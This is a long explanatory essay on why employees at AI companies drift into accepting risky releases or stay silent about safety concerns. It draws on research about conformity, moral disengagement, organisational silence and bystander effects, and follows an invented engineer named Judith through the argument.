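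Bandura thought moral justification, euphemism and flattering comparison were most powerful in combination, because they can make people proud of conduct they would otherwise feel guilty about. An engineer who believes that releasing early protects the world from a worse company will feel that she is doing good by working late on the release. Bandura also thought that disengagement happens gradually and that people may not notice it. One of his examples is a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it after he got home, but eventually "it was just another job".

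This theory is difficult to apply because every excuse in the table could be true and relevant. A rival may really do no testing, and 0.02% may be a good estimate. A critic who knows the list can find moral disengagement in almost any defence. A defence should be judged by whether the speaker checked the facts. A product manager who counts the complaints and finds three in a million conversations has looked at the consequences, even if one disagrees with his conclusion.

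### Normalisation of deviance

The explanations so far concern individual psychology, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation's standards can shift. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after take-off in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the rocket boosters.

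Engineers had known about damage to these rings since 1981. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, so the first scorched ring was unexpected. The engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something its own earlier standard ruled out. On the eve of the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters did object because of the cold weather. Their managers overruled them, partly because the engineers' data looked weak against a long record of successful flights.

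Vaughan argued that schedule and budget pressures had shaped what counted as normal long before that evening, and that most people involved were following the rules. She rejected the popular account in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Calculations and signatures supported each decision to accept damage. An AI company therefore can't rely on a process just because it looks careful. Judith's four waivers were all properly filled in, and the fourth could cite the other three as precedents.

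Her employer had even less chance than the shuttle engineers to notice the change. The engineers could recover the boosters from the sea and measure the scorching, but an AI company that stops testing long conversations has nothing to measure unless someone reads the logs. However, Vaughan studied a disaster. Organisations also relax many rules that were too strict to begin with, and those cases get little study, so Vaughan's case shows how normalisation can happen but not how often it does harm.

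### Group pressure

Nobody argued at Judith's second release. The best-known experiments on how a unanimous group affects a person's judgement are by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. He had secretly told all but one student in each group to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People matching such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that the 123 students without instructions gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of these students never gave the group's wrong answer.

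The number of opponents mattered less than their unanimity. A single opponent had little effect, three produced nearly the full effect, and larger majorities added hardly anything. But when one other person in the room gave the correct answers, errors fell to about a quarter. Errors dropped to 9% even when the partner was more wrong than the majority. Students liked the truthful partner and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

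Asch then tested what happened when the student lost his ally. When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the student gave in about as often as if he had never had support. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, the student's errors rose less. If the same holds in companies, a respected critic who publicly adopts the majority view does more to silence the remaining doubters than one who resigns, though a classroom experiment may not reflect how people behave in a company.

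Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the basic experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate was 25%. They also asked political questions, again after the planted participants had answered. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader did not test the effect of an ally.

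People can say what a group says without believing it. Some of Asch's students quickly decided that they must be wrong, while others went along so as not to spoil his results. Only the first group resembles conformity as this reference uses the word. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) provides better evidence on belief, from a study that asked 58 people about a local political issue. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 38% changed their opinion after a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, but only 8% did after reading information that contradicted their view. The study was small, and some of those who changed their minds may just have heard a good argument.

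### A newcomer on an unworried team

These experiments last an hour or less, but a simple model can show how such pressure might work over a year. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others while remaining partly attached to their initial opinions. The numbers in the version below are illustrative, and no one has measured them in an AI company.

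Concern runs from 0 (no worry) to 100 (certain that the product is dangerous). A newcomer arrives at 80 and joins four colleagues who are all at 10. To keep things simple, the colleagues never change. Each month her view is a mixture of three things:

new view = 0.1 × first view + 0.7 × last month's view + 0.2 × colleagues' average

After one month her concern is 8 + 56 + 2 = 66. If an ally who stays at 80 replaces one of the four colleagues, the colleagues' average rises from 10 to 27.5, and her concern after a month is 69.5.

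| End of month | No ally | One ally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 66 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 57 |
| 6 | 39 | 49 |
| 12 | 34 | 45 |

Suppose she objects in meetings as long as her concern is at least 40. She stops in the sixth month if she has no ally, but with an ally she never stops, because her concern settles at 45 instead of 33. If the ally leaves after a year and an unworried person takes his place, her concern falls below 40 two months later and she stops objecting.

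The formula doesn't include evidence about the product. Her concern halves within six months although she has learned only what her colleagues think. This can still be sensible if the four of them examined the product separately and each concluded that it was safe. Their agreement is then good evidence, and she should move towards their view. But if they also arrived worried and gradually conformed, their agreement is weak evidence about the product. She can't easily tell which happened.

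The model probably understates an ally's effect. It treats him as one voice in four, whereas Asch found that a single supporter reduced errors by about three quarters. It also leaves out everything the newcomer wants for herself.

### Motivated reasoning and Zarkesh's letter

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one needs or wants. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest affects judgement automatically and often unconsciously, whereas working out what one owes to others usually takes deliberate thought. People therefore find it hard to notice this influence, let alone correct for it. For employees of AI companies, such interests include unvested shares and the wish to keep thinking well of their work. The deep-learning pioneer Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize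 safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, recognises that wish in his own past.

Shaya Zarkesh's open letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed recent account of this from inside a leading AI company. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic once doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, but now thinks it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to Zarkesh, competitive pressure also led Anthropic to abandon two safety policies: a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions, and a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it does not store a business customer's exchanges with the model.

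Zarkesh thinks sincere people came to accept all this because of their opinion of competitors. Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead. The more charitably its staff think of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the harder it is to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds, so the company has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its rivals. Individuals have the same incentive, because people whose identity rests on altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling". Being surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning colleagues with the same biases made those biases harder to see. Zarkesh began to question Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but did not grasp the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

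In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research, precedents for transparency, work on regulation and an enormous contribution to public awareness of the risks. Zarkesh also acknowledges recent sacrifices that the company made before any rival had matched them: bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh does not attack the people involved as bad, but still finds the company's overall effect hard to justify, because it sped up the race and because its hostile view of competitors and China hampered cooperation.

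Zarkesh's confession of bias is unusual evidence, since most people have no reason to invent one. But someone who has given up a job at Anthropic also has a motive to believe that leaving was right, which can bias their reasoning too. Zarkesh's account also cannot show how many of those who stayed have the same bias.

### Telling drift from learning

The obvious reply to Zarkesh is that the facts changed. A company that could once hope to influence the field while slightly behind the leading developers may find that other developers ignore it, and that governments and customers listen to whoever has the best model. It would be stubborn not to change strategy in response.

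Anthropic gave similar reasons in February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It replaced the old commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

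Some of these reasons are better evidence of learning than others. The company could discover only by trying its tests that they gave ambiguous results. But competition was already obvious in 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy, so a promise to pause should have taken it into account. A defender can answer that in 2023 there was still a fair chance that governments would make everybody pause, and that this chance later shrank. That is a real change in the facts, though it supported the conclusion that suited the company's commercial interests.

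Writing limits down in advance makes such changes easier to judge. Anthropic's critics can examine this one because the earlier promise was public and dated. An employee can do the same by listing, before starting a job, what would make her object or resign, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. The limits have to be concrete, such as "if we release twice without testing long conversations," which Judith would have crossed by her second waiver. "If the company stops caring about safety" is useless because the employee's idea of caring can change too. If she crosses a limit, she has to explain what she has learned since writing it, though she hasn't necessarily drifted, since the limit may have been foolish.

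The timing of an argument is also informative. The company needed the waiver before the justification for it appeared. If Judith had instead concluded from test results that the rule was unnecessary before the rival's launch, her conclusion could not have been a response to the launch. Another check is to describe the original practice, the present one and the reasons for the change to a competent outsider, who sees the whole change at once instead of in small steps. New employees are less suitable for this because they chose to join the company as it is now.

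Beliefs that change only to suit the business are suspect. The delayed training run counts in Anthropic's favour because a company that had only drifted with its commercial interests would be unlikely to have chosen it. Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision, since the letter describes these sacrifices as recent.

This test can be applied to a current dispute. OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible yardstick for slowing AI development. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, but granted that the measure is a rough guide to danger and may suit OpenAI. The letter warned that Anthropic could find reasonable objections to almost any such mechanism and might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring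 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Either an honest expert or one swayed by the company's interests could have made that argument. It would be more revealing to see whether Anthropic raises equally demanding objections to a yardstick that would slow its rivals more than itself.

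### Responsibility for a view one drifted into

By her ninth month Judith thought the releases were harmless. Whether she is to blame for them depends on how she came to think so. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment he would have known was dangerous if he had kept up with the medical journals. He means well, and if he is to blame, it is at least partly for the earlier failure that left him ignorant. Judith failed in a similar way when she signed a waiver without asking for the results of the last test.

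Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. An employee who conforms gradually may never have knowingly done wrong, because each step seemed acceptable when she took it. On Rosen's view, she may therefore not be to blame for anything.

That conclusion is hard to accept for people whose signature is supposed to mean something. Judith could see that the tests had stopped, even if she didn't believe she was doing wrong. She could have found out why by sending one message, and the possible harm was serious. A reasonable standard would hold people responsible for what they could easily have checked, and expect more of those who approve releases as part of their job. By that standard she is to blame, though less than a colleague who signed the same form after reading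 the conversations in the logs.

Her mistake was also mainly about facts. Another engineer might know that the assistant harms some distressed users but have gradually come to believe that this is acceptable. Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), argues that false moral beliefs like this do not excuse wrongdoing. If she is right, the engineer's colleagues may have changed his values, but that does not excuse him.

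Affected ignorance is worse. Thomas Aquinas used this term from medieval philosophy for ignorance that a person chooses, for example to avoid being held back from doing wrong. Bandura's modern example is Frank Terpil, an American arms dealer who avoided learning what his customers did with the weapons. "I don't ever want to know that," Terpil said. An engineer who never opens the logs because he suspects what is in them is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. He is to blame because his suspicion already gives him a reason to look.

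Companies that make this kind of ignorance easy share the blame for it. *Excuses, excuses* argues that the market has created environments in which AI developers can be unthinking about their own responsibilities, and that this is morally unjustifiable. If a manager keeps bad news from reaching the people who sign off, some of the blame for their ignorance shifts to the manager.

### Concerns that nobody ever voiced

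When an employee drops a concern in this way, the company receives no complaint and has nothing to investigate. Its records show that the team approved the release unanimously. A director will naturally assume that several people checked it, and so will the next newcomer, who then feels the same pressure to agree.

The loss from conformity can be large even if most employees' worries are mistaken. Suppose that ten engineers each have a 30% chance of recognising a particular fault. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them recognises it is about 97%. If nine of them adopt the tenth's opinion, the chance is only 30%, although the company still counts ten approvals. Asch wrote at the end of his article that consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently from experience and insight.

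Employees asked later will not remember many of the concerns they once had. All the students who yielded in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had done so, and someone whose concern faded over a year has even less to remember. The company would do better to collect concerns early, for example by asking new employees to write down in their first month whatever strikes them as wrong, and going through the list with them a year later. Some entries will turn out to rest on a misunderstanding, which the employee will be able to explain. If an entry no longer worries her and she can't say why, the company should investigate it.

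## Neutral non-involvement

An employee whose concern has faded has nothing left to report. Others go on believing for months or years that a product does harm, and still neither act nor speak. Managers can rarely tell the two apart, since both do their work and raise no objection. People keep a concern to themselves in four main ways:

- They treat ethics as another team's job.
- They stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking or expect it to achieve nothing.
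- They become fatalistic about the race between AI companies and attend only to their own part of it.
- They quietly move to work they find acceptable and leave the rest to others.

These motives can overlap. When Judith, the engineer in the invented example, moved to the payments team, she may have kept quiet both because she wanted less ethically troubling work and because she feared losing her unvested shares.

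### Work that hides its final use

Engineers build large software systems out of modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant may begin as academic research, become a free model in a public library of code, and reach the plant through a contractor who adapts it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

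Non-involvement was easiest for employees furthest from the finished product. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to produce gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing parts, expected whoever used them next to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. People closer to the finished product also found ways to keep their distance. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

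Job descriptions had a similar effect. One engineer didn't think about responsible AI at work because nobody had given him time for it. A researcher who spent his days talking to customers could have contributed to his company's ethics assessments, but engineers often filled those in, and he said contributing wasn't his role. At another company, executives cancelled two of a team's large contracts over ethical concerns, and a member of the team found out from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

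Engineers' non-involvement is partly excusable. The author of a general-purpose image library can't foresee every use of it, and a company where every engineer investigated every use would get little done. But interviewees could think about harm when they weren't acting as engineers. When acquaintances asked one of them whether his work got people killed by drones, he couldn't deny it, because others had used AI for that.

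### Passing responsibility up and down

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia about who is responsible for the effects of an AI system. A third each came from companies, public bodies and universities. Many assigned responsibility upwards, to the law, their employer or the client. One said that an organisation's first question is always "is this legal?" and that ethics is "nice to think about". Another used the employer's motto as a guide but couldn't remember what its letters stood for. Practitioners also assigned responsibility downwards, to users and even to the machines, which may keep changing after release.

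The practitioners also accepted some of the responsibility themselves. Clients told them what to build but seldom understood the technology well enough to say how, so practitioners had to make many choices alone, and some worried that they had chosen badly. They also had reason to hold others responsible, since laws bind companies and clients decide what to buy. Problems arise when everyone relies on someone else at once. A client may assume that the experts would have objected to anything dangerous, while the experts assume that the client has weighed the danger. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment of this kind, in which each firm along the chain can plausibly blame another.

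In an older study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies and compared their concerns with their actions. The companies' products included software for healthcare, factories and vehicles. All six people agreed that considering ethics was useful, but said their development practices did not do so. People at all five companies worried about whether their developers could understand how the system reached its results, but only three companies had taken clear action. One senior data scientist was concerned about responsibility for possible harm, but the researchers found no action he or she had taken to address it.

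The interviewees ultimately left responsibility to the users. But they thought that users, such as workers in a paper mill, had little need to know what happened inside the system, so it is hard to see how those users could catch its mistakes. Vakkuri and colleagues blamed the inaction largely on a lack of practical tools and methods. That may well have been right in 2019, when the field was young, and someone who doesn't know how to act on a worry isn't necessarily avoiding it. The study had six interviewees and describes a few companies at an early stage.

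### When others could act too

Judith might have told herself that somebody else had read those logs. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the effect of this belief in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One supposed participant was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help.

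| Listeners, as the student believed | Went for help before the seizure ended |
| --- | --- |
| The student alone | 85% |
| The student and one other | 62% |
| The student and four others | 31% |

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility: when several people could help, each feels less duty to help and expects less of the blame if no one does. Bandura used the same term for people who each perform a small part of a harmful act, but these students had no part in the harm and only had to interrupt it. Those who did nothing weren't indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about whether to help. Judith could likewise have spent her half-year of silence putting off a decision from week to week.

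The victim is more likely to get help than the table suggests. If each of five listeners has an independent 31% chance of helping in time, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, which is almost the same as with a single listener.

Footage of real conflicts is even more encouraging. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten, and usually several did. Although an individual may feel less responsible in a crowd, somebody was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

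Companies lack some of the conditions that lead bystanders to intervene on a street. Everyone present at a street fight can see it and can see whether anyone has stepped in, but an engineer who finds disturbing logs can't see whether a colleague has reported them. She can also hesitate for months. And because the company employs safety staff, she can reasonably assume that they already know. But she can easily check with a one-line message, and if she avoids sending it, she is no longer just relying on colleagues to do their jobs.

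### Silence as the safe choice

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that whole workforces keep quiet because employees come to share a belief that raising problems is useless or dangerous. They traced this belief to managers who dislike criticism, think they know best and regard agreement as a sign of health. Such managers tend to centralise decisions and provide few ways of commenting on them. Employees form the belief in response and pass it on to newcomers. The paper presented no new data, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees from various industries, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss.

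People may also bring their caution with them. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), identified five beliefs that employees take for granted:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before mentioning a problem.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

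Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain who stayed silent. The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up seems especially harmful in AI work, where the first sign of a fault may be three odd conversations among a million. An engineer who waits until she can prove a pattern may not speak up until after the release. She may also be right that her company expects such proof, since some of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed needed stronger evidence to slow a feature than their employer required to launch one.

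*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares. The 82% covers concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety. It is close to the 85% found in ordinary offices in 2003, so it doesn't show that employees of AI companies are unusually likely to stay silent.

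Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software workers, mostly outside the leading AI companies, of whom 123 saw ethical issues in their employer's software. When asked about giving senior colleagues their views, only 19% of those who answered said they rarely or never did so. This more encouraging result is compatible with the other survey, which worded its question differently, because someone who usually speaks up may still have kept quiet once.

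Olson and colleagues also found that people who gave their views more often tended to report more influence on the product. Speaking up may work better than silent employees believe, or people may speak up mainly where they expect to be heard. An employee who is sure that speaking up is futile never tries it, so she has little chance of finding out whether she is right.

Evidence from the leading AI companies is thinner. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of them did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Advocacy groups tend to hear from worried people, and a few quotations can't show how common such fears are. AIWI and Coventry University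 have also developed a survey of staff at six leading AI companies about barriers to speaking up, which could provide a better estimate.

Employees may speak frankly with each other but fear speaking in public. At Google DeepMind in London, many staff had signed a clause that forbids them to disparage the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a *Washington Post* report that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, where some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people, whether or not a court would enforce it.

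Loyalty to colleagues, like fear, can keep employees from reporting concerns. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they shared a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. If an engineer's report delays a launch, she and her colleagues may all lose money.

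### Fatalism about the race

After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon gave TIME magazine another reason for silence, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening. They decide the best they can do is "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they think there is a decent chance that the whole thing spirals out of control.

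This is one person's account of what other people were thinking. Coxon had concluded that leaving was worthwhile, and so might interpret a colleague's considered plan as resigned acceptance. There is also evidence of argument inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources described debates over whether to keep such models internal, and even whether to train new ones.

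Most of what an employee can influence is smaller than the race itself, such as a test, a safeguard or the date of one release, though a fatalist may be right that no single employee can stop the race. The pace can also change. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. These examples show that a company can slow down while its rivals are still racing, but not that objections from ordinary staff made the difference.

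Fatalism also helps bring about what it predicts. If a thousand people each decide that their objection would change nothing, their leaders hear no objections and may take the silence for agreement. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Executives are more likely to lose touch when employees stay silent. *No One to Blame* (2026) treats the portrayal of AI as inevitable or beyond human control as one of the conditions under which nobody is held accountable for its effects.

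### Quiet refusal

Some employees act on a concern without saying so. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worked on a team that built computer-vision systems for quality control. A client asked the team for "object tracking". When she watched the training videos, she saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. The system would follow their movements and record anyone who took a break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away.

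In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys an order on grounds of conscience and the authorities know it, from conscientious evasion, in which the person hides the disobedience. Rawls was writing about law, and his example of evasion was secretly breaking a law that required people to return escaped slaves. Evasion can therefore be highly principled, particularly when openness would defeat its purpose.

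The garment team had some reason for secrecy, since their employer might have given the project to a more willing team. But because the employer never learned that they thought the work was wrong, its sales staff could accept the same request from the next client. The first client could also still take the videos to another supplier. The engineers avoided doing the work themselves, which matters morally, but they may have done little for the workers.

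Declining a task can be principled or evasive, depending partly on what the person does about whoever gets it next. An engineer who asks for other work, gives her real reason and warns her successor leaves the company better informed, though if she objects openly, she has moved from non-involvement to dissent. Judith hid her real reason, so her replacement had no cause to look for the conversations.

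It also matters whether an employee would refuse the same task if it came with a promotion. If she raises ethical objections only to dull projects, she is probably trying to avoid boring work.

### Whether anyone who stays can be neutral

Employees who stay out of ethical disputes often think of themselves as neutral. They can be neutral in an argument, for instance by taking no view on whether their company has sped up the AI race, but the effects of their work aren't neutral because it improves the company's products every day.

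Large organisations make each person's contribution look negligible. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), arguing that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. He judged individuals by what they had contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than holding only the person at the top responsible or holding everyone responsible collectively.

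On this approach, Judith's work on the payments team adds only a little to her responsibility for what the assistant does to its users. Her silence is harder to excuse, because she knew about the conversations, and her unvested shares were a strong temptation to stay quiet but did not compel her to. She would be no less responsible if five colleagues had also read the logs, since each of them could have reported what they knew. Philosophers disagree about how far a small contribution makes someone complicit in the whole.

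Fear can be a better excuse, particularly for an employee whose visa depends on her job. If her managers have punished people for raising problems, they share the blame for her silence.

Silence is also harder to defend when the company doesn't already know about the problem. Leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that AI development is dangerous and may be moving too fast. An engineer who keeps quiet about that general danger withholds no information from them, although her objection might still add some pressure. If she keeps quiet about a particular failure in the logs, she may be withholding something nobody else has noticed, though employees may well feel guiltier about staying silent on the general danger.

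According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson thought organisations could be designed to reduce the problem, and proposed creating separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. OpenAI may have moved away from such a separation by merging safety and research.

### In defence of narrow, careful work

A junior engineer can't decide when her company releases a model, but she can often decide how thoroughly to test the part she writes. She may know a great deal about that part and very little about geopolitics or the company's finances. She may prevent more harm by using her limited time and credibility where she has some control than by joining every argument about the company's direction. Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, but he grants that insiders have far more information and resources to do good with than the public.

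Widder and Nafus describe a team for whom this approach seems to have worked. The team was building a product that scanned people's bodies and tracked changes in them. Its members held structured sessions to imagine how a user might have a bad experience, tried the scanner on themselves and discussed their reactions, which were sometimes intensely personal. They changed the design after pilot studies. They didn't need authority over the company to do this, because the likely harms came from the product the team controlled.

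The defence is weaker when the harm lies outside the employee's own work. Another interviewee, who did AI research for the military, worried about measurable bias in the weapons but was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of whom to target. Careful work on a component can make a harmful system more effective. A lack of authority explains only why an employee didn't stop a release, since anyone can report what they have seen in writing to the person who decides. Narrow work is therefore a good reason to leave many arguments to others, but a poor reason for not reporting a known fault.

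### What the company never hears

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that a software company can have the knowledge to prevent a harm while the people making the decisions lack it. The developer knows how the system behaves, while somebody else knows who will use it. The developer may not recognise that a technical detail matters ethically, such as the system keeping a user's data for 72 hours after deletion. If she does, managers may trust her on the code but discount her opinion of how it affects people.

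To illustrate how these losses compound, suppose that half of the important facts reach someone who knows enough about the users, that this person sees the ethical side of half of those, and that managers believe half of the resulting warnings. One fact in eight then affects a decision, or one in sixteen if employees also keep half of their warnings to themselves. Persuading everybody to speak would double the number of facts that affect decisions, but seven in eight would still have no effect. Gogoll's argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured these proportions, but it gives a reason to doubt that encouraging people to speak up is enough.

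Silence also misleads managers. Judith's employer has a record of an engineer who took an interest in payments, and the garment team's employer has one of a client who lost interest. Neither record would lead anyone to ask whether something was wrong, and the next team to build a similar product will not be warned.

However, this knowledge exists, unlike the results of tests that nobody ran, so the company can ask for it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends anonymous surveys and reporting systems, and clear instructions about what employees should tell outside reviewers. A manager could also ask everyone who changes teams what their successor should know and whether anything about the product worried them. Judith might have lied if asked, but nobody asked her for half a year, so she could keep putting off the decision.

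## Dissent from inside the company

After six months of silence, Judith, the engineer in the invented example, wrote to the head of product. Most concerns start lower down, in a conversation with the product team, and go higher only if someone keeps raising them. The next steps are a written case, a formal review, a hotline or the board, and sometimes an open refusal or a public statement. Each step has its own decision-maker, and a concern can stop at any step.

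### Persuading the product team

The product manager is usually the first to decide whether to act on an ethical concern. *Minimum Viable Ethics* describes how ethics staff at eight technology companies tried to win over product managers in the early 2020s. Product teams often didn't have to tell ethics staff what they were building, so ethics staff made friends on those teams, gave talks about well-known scandals, and looked for managers who cared about ethics and had time to spare. They also chose to work on heavily used products, to show executives what they could do, and on neglected ones, where they could safely try out a method.

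One interviewee had belonged to a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. When a product team is too busy to talk to a team like this, the concern goes no further. Often nobody has written anything down, so the next person to notice the problem has no record to build on.

### Making a written case

A product team can measure the benefits of a feature, but harm from a new system is often speculative. Ethics staff therefore try to measure it. At one company they added a fairness metric to the software that engineers used to compare versions of a product, although engineers could still ignore the result. Interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring didn't disrupt anyone's plans. Measuring could still be hard, and one group without proper access to the product as customers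 would use it had to write programs to collect its output from outside.

Legal risk was the most persuasive argument. According to one interviewee, a lawyer who says a change is legally required can override any executive's objections. Employees also presented ethical problems as product flaws, for example by describing biased treatment of some users as a poor user experience. In a crisis, such as a press scandal, companies briefly let employees impose fixes that they would normally have had to negotiate.

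These arguments turn an ethical concern into something the company already worries about. Concerns that can't be translated this way usually go no further. A manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no foreseeable legal risk and a fix would badly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Harms to small groups of users were also passed over, because fixing them didn't help meet any target. The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product a company can release. Judith's employer was practising minimum viable ethics when it postponed the sale to schools, where a lawsuit was most likely, but kept the waivers for lonely adults.

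### Formal review

Some of the eight companies required an ethics review before every release, alongside the usual checks on privacy and security. Product teams expected this review and had to think about harms in advance. They submitted risk assessments and test results, which senior leaders sometimes read closely enough to suspect cherry-picked data. Reviewers could require essential changes before the release and leave those that would take longer for a later version.

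A review gives a concern a written record and a deadline, but reviewers seldom make the final decision. A scientist at a company with well-defined procedures was told to examine a major product in the three months before launch, and was told at the same time, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another dispute, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the feature because it would help sales, and accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. Several ethics staff did not resent this, as they thought their job was to supply good analysis and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against everything else.

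At the leading AI companies, reviews of dangerous AI abilities go to senior decision-makers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sends such questions to internal councils. Under all three systems, a safety researcher who finds a problem advises people who also have to keep the company competitive.

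### Hotlines and the board

An employee who has lost the argument in a review can report the matter through other channels. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and also runs an anonymous hotline. Its Preparedness Framework directs employees to the same policy if they think the company has broken the framework. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches, and promised a way to reach the board if the report concerned that officer. Google's company-wide code of conduct directs employees to managers, human resources or a helpline that accepts anonymous reports.

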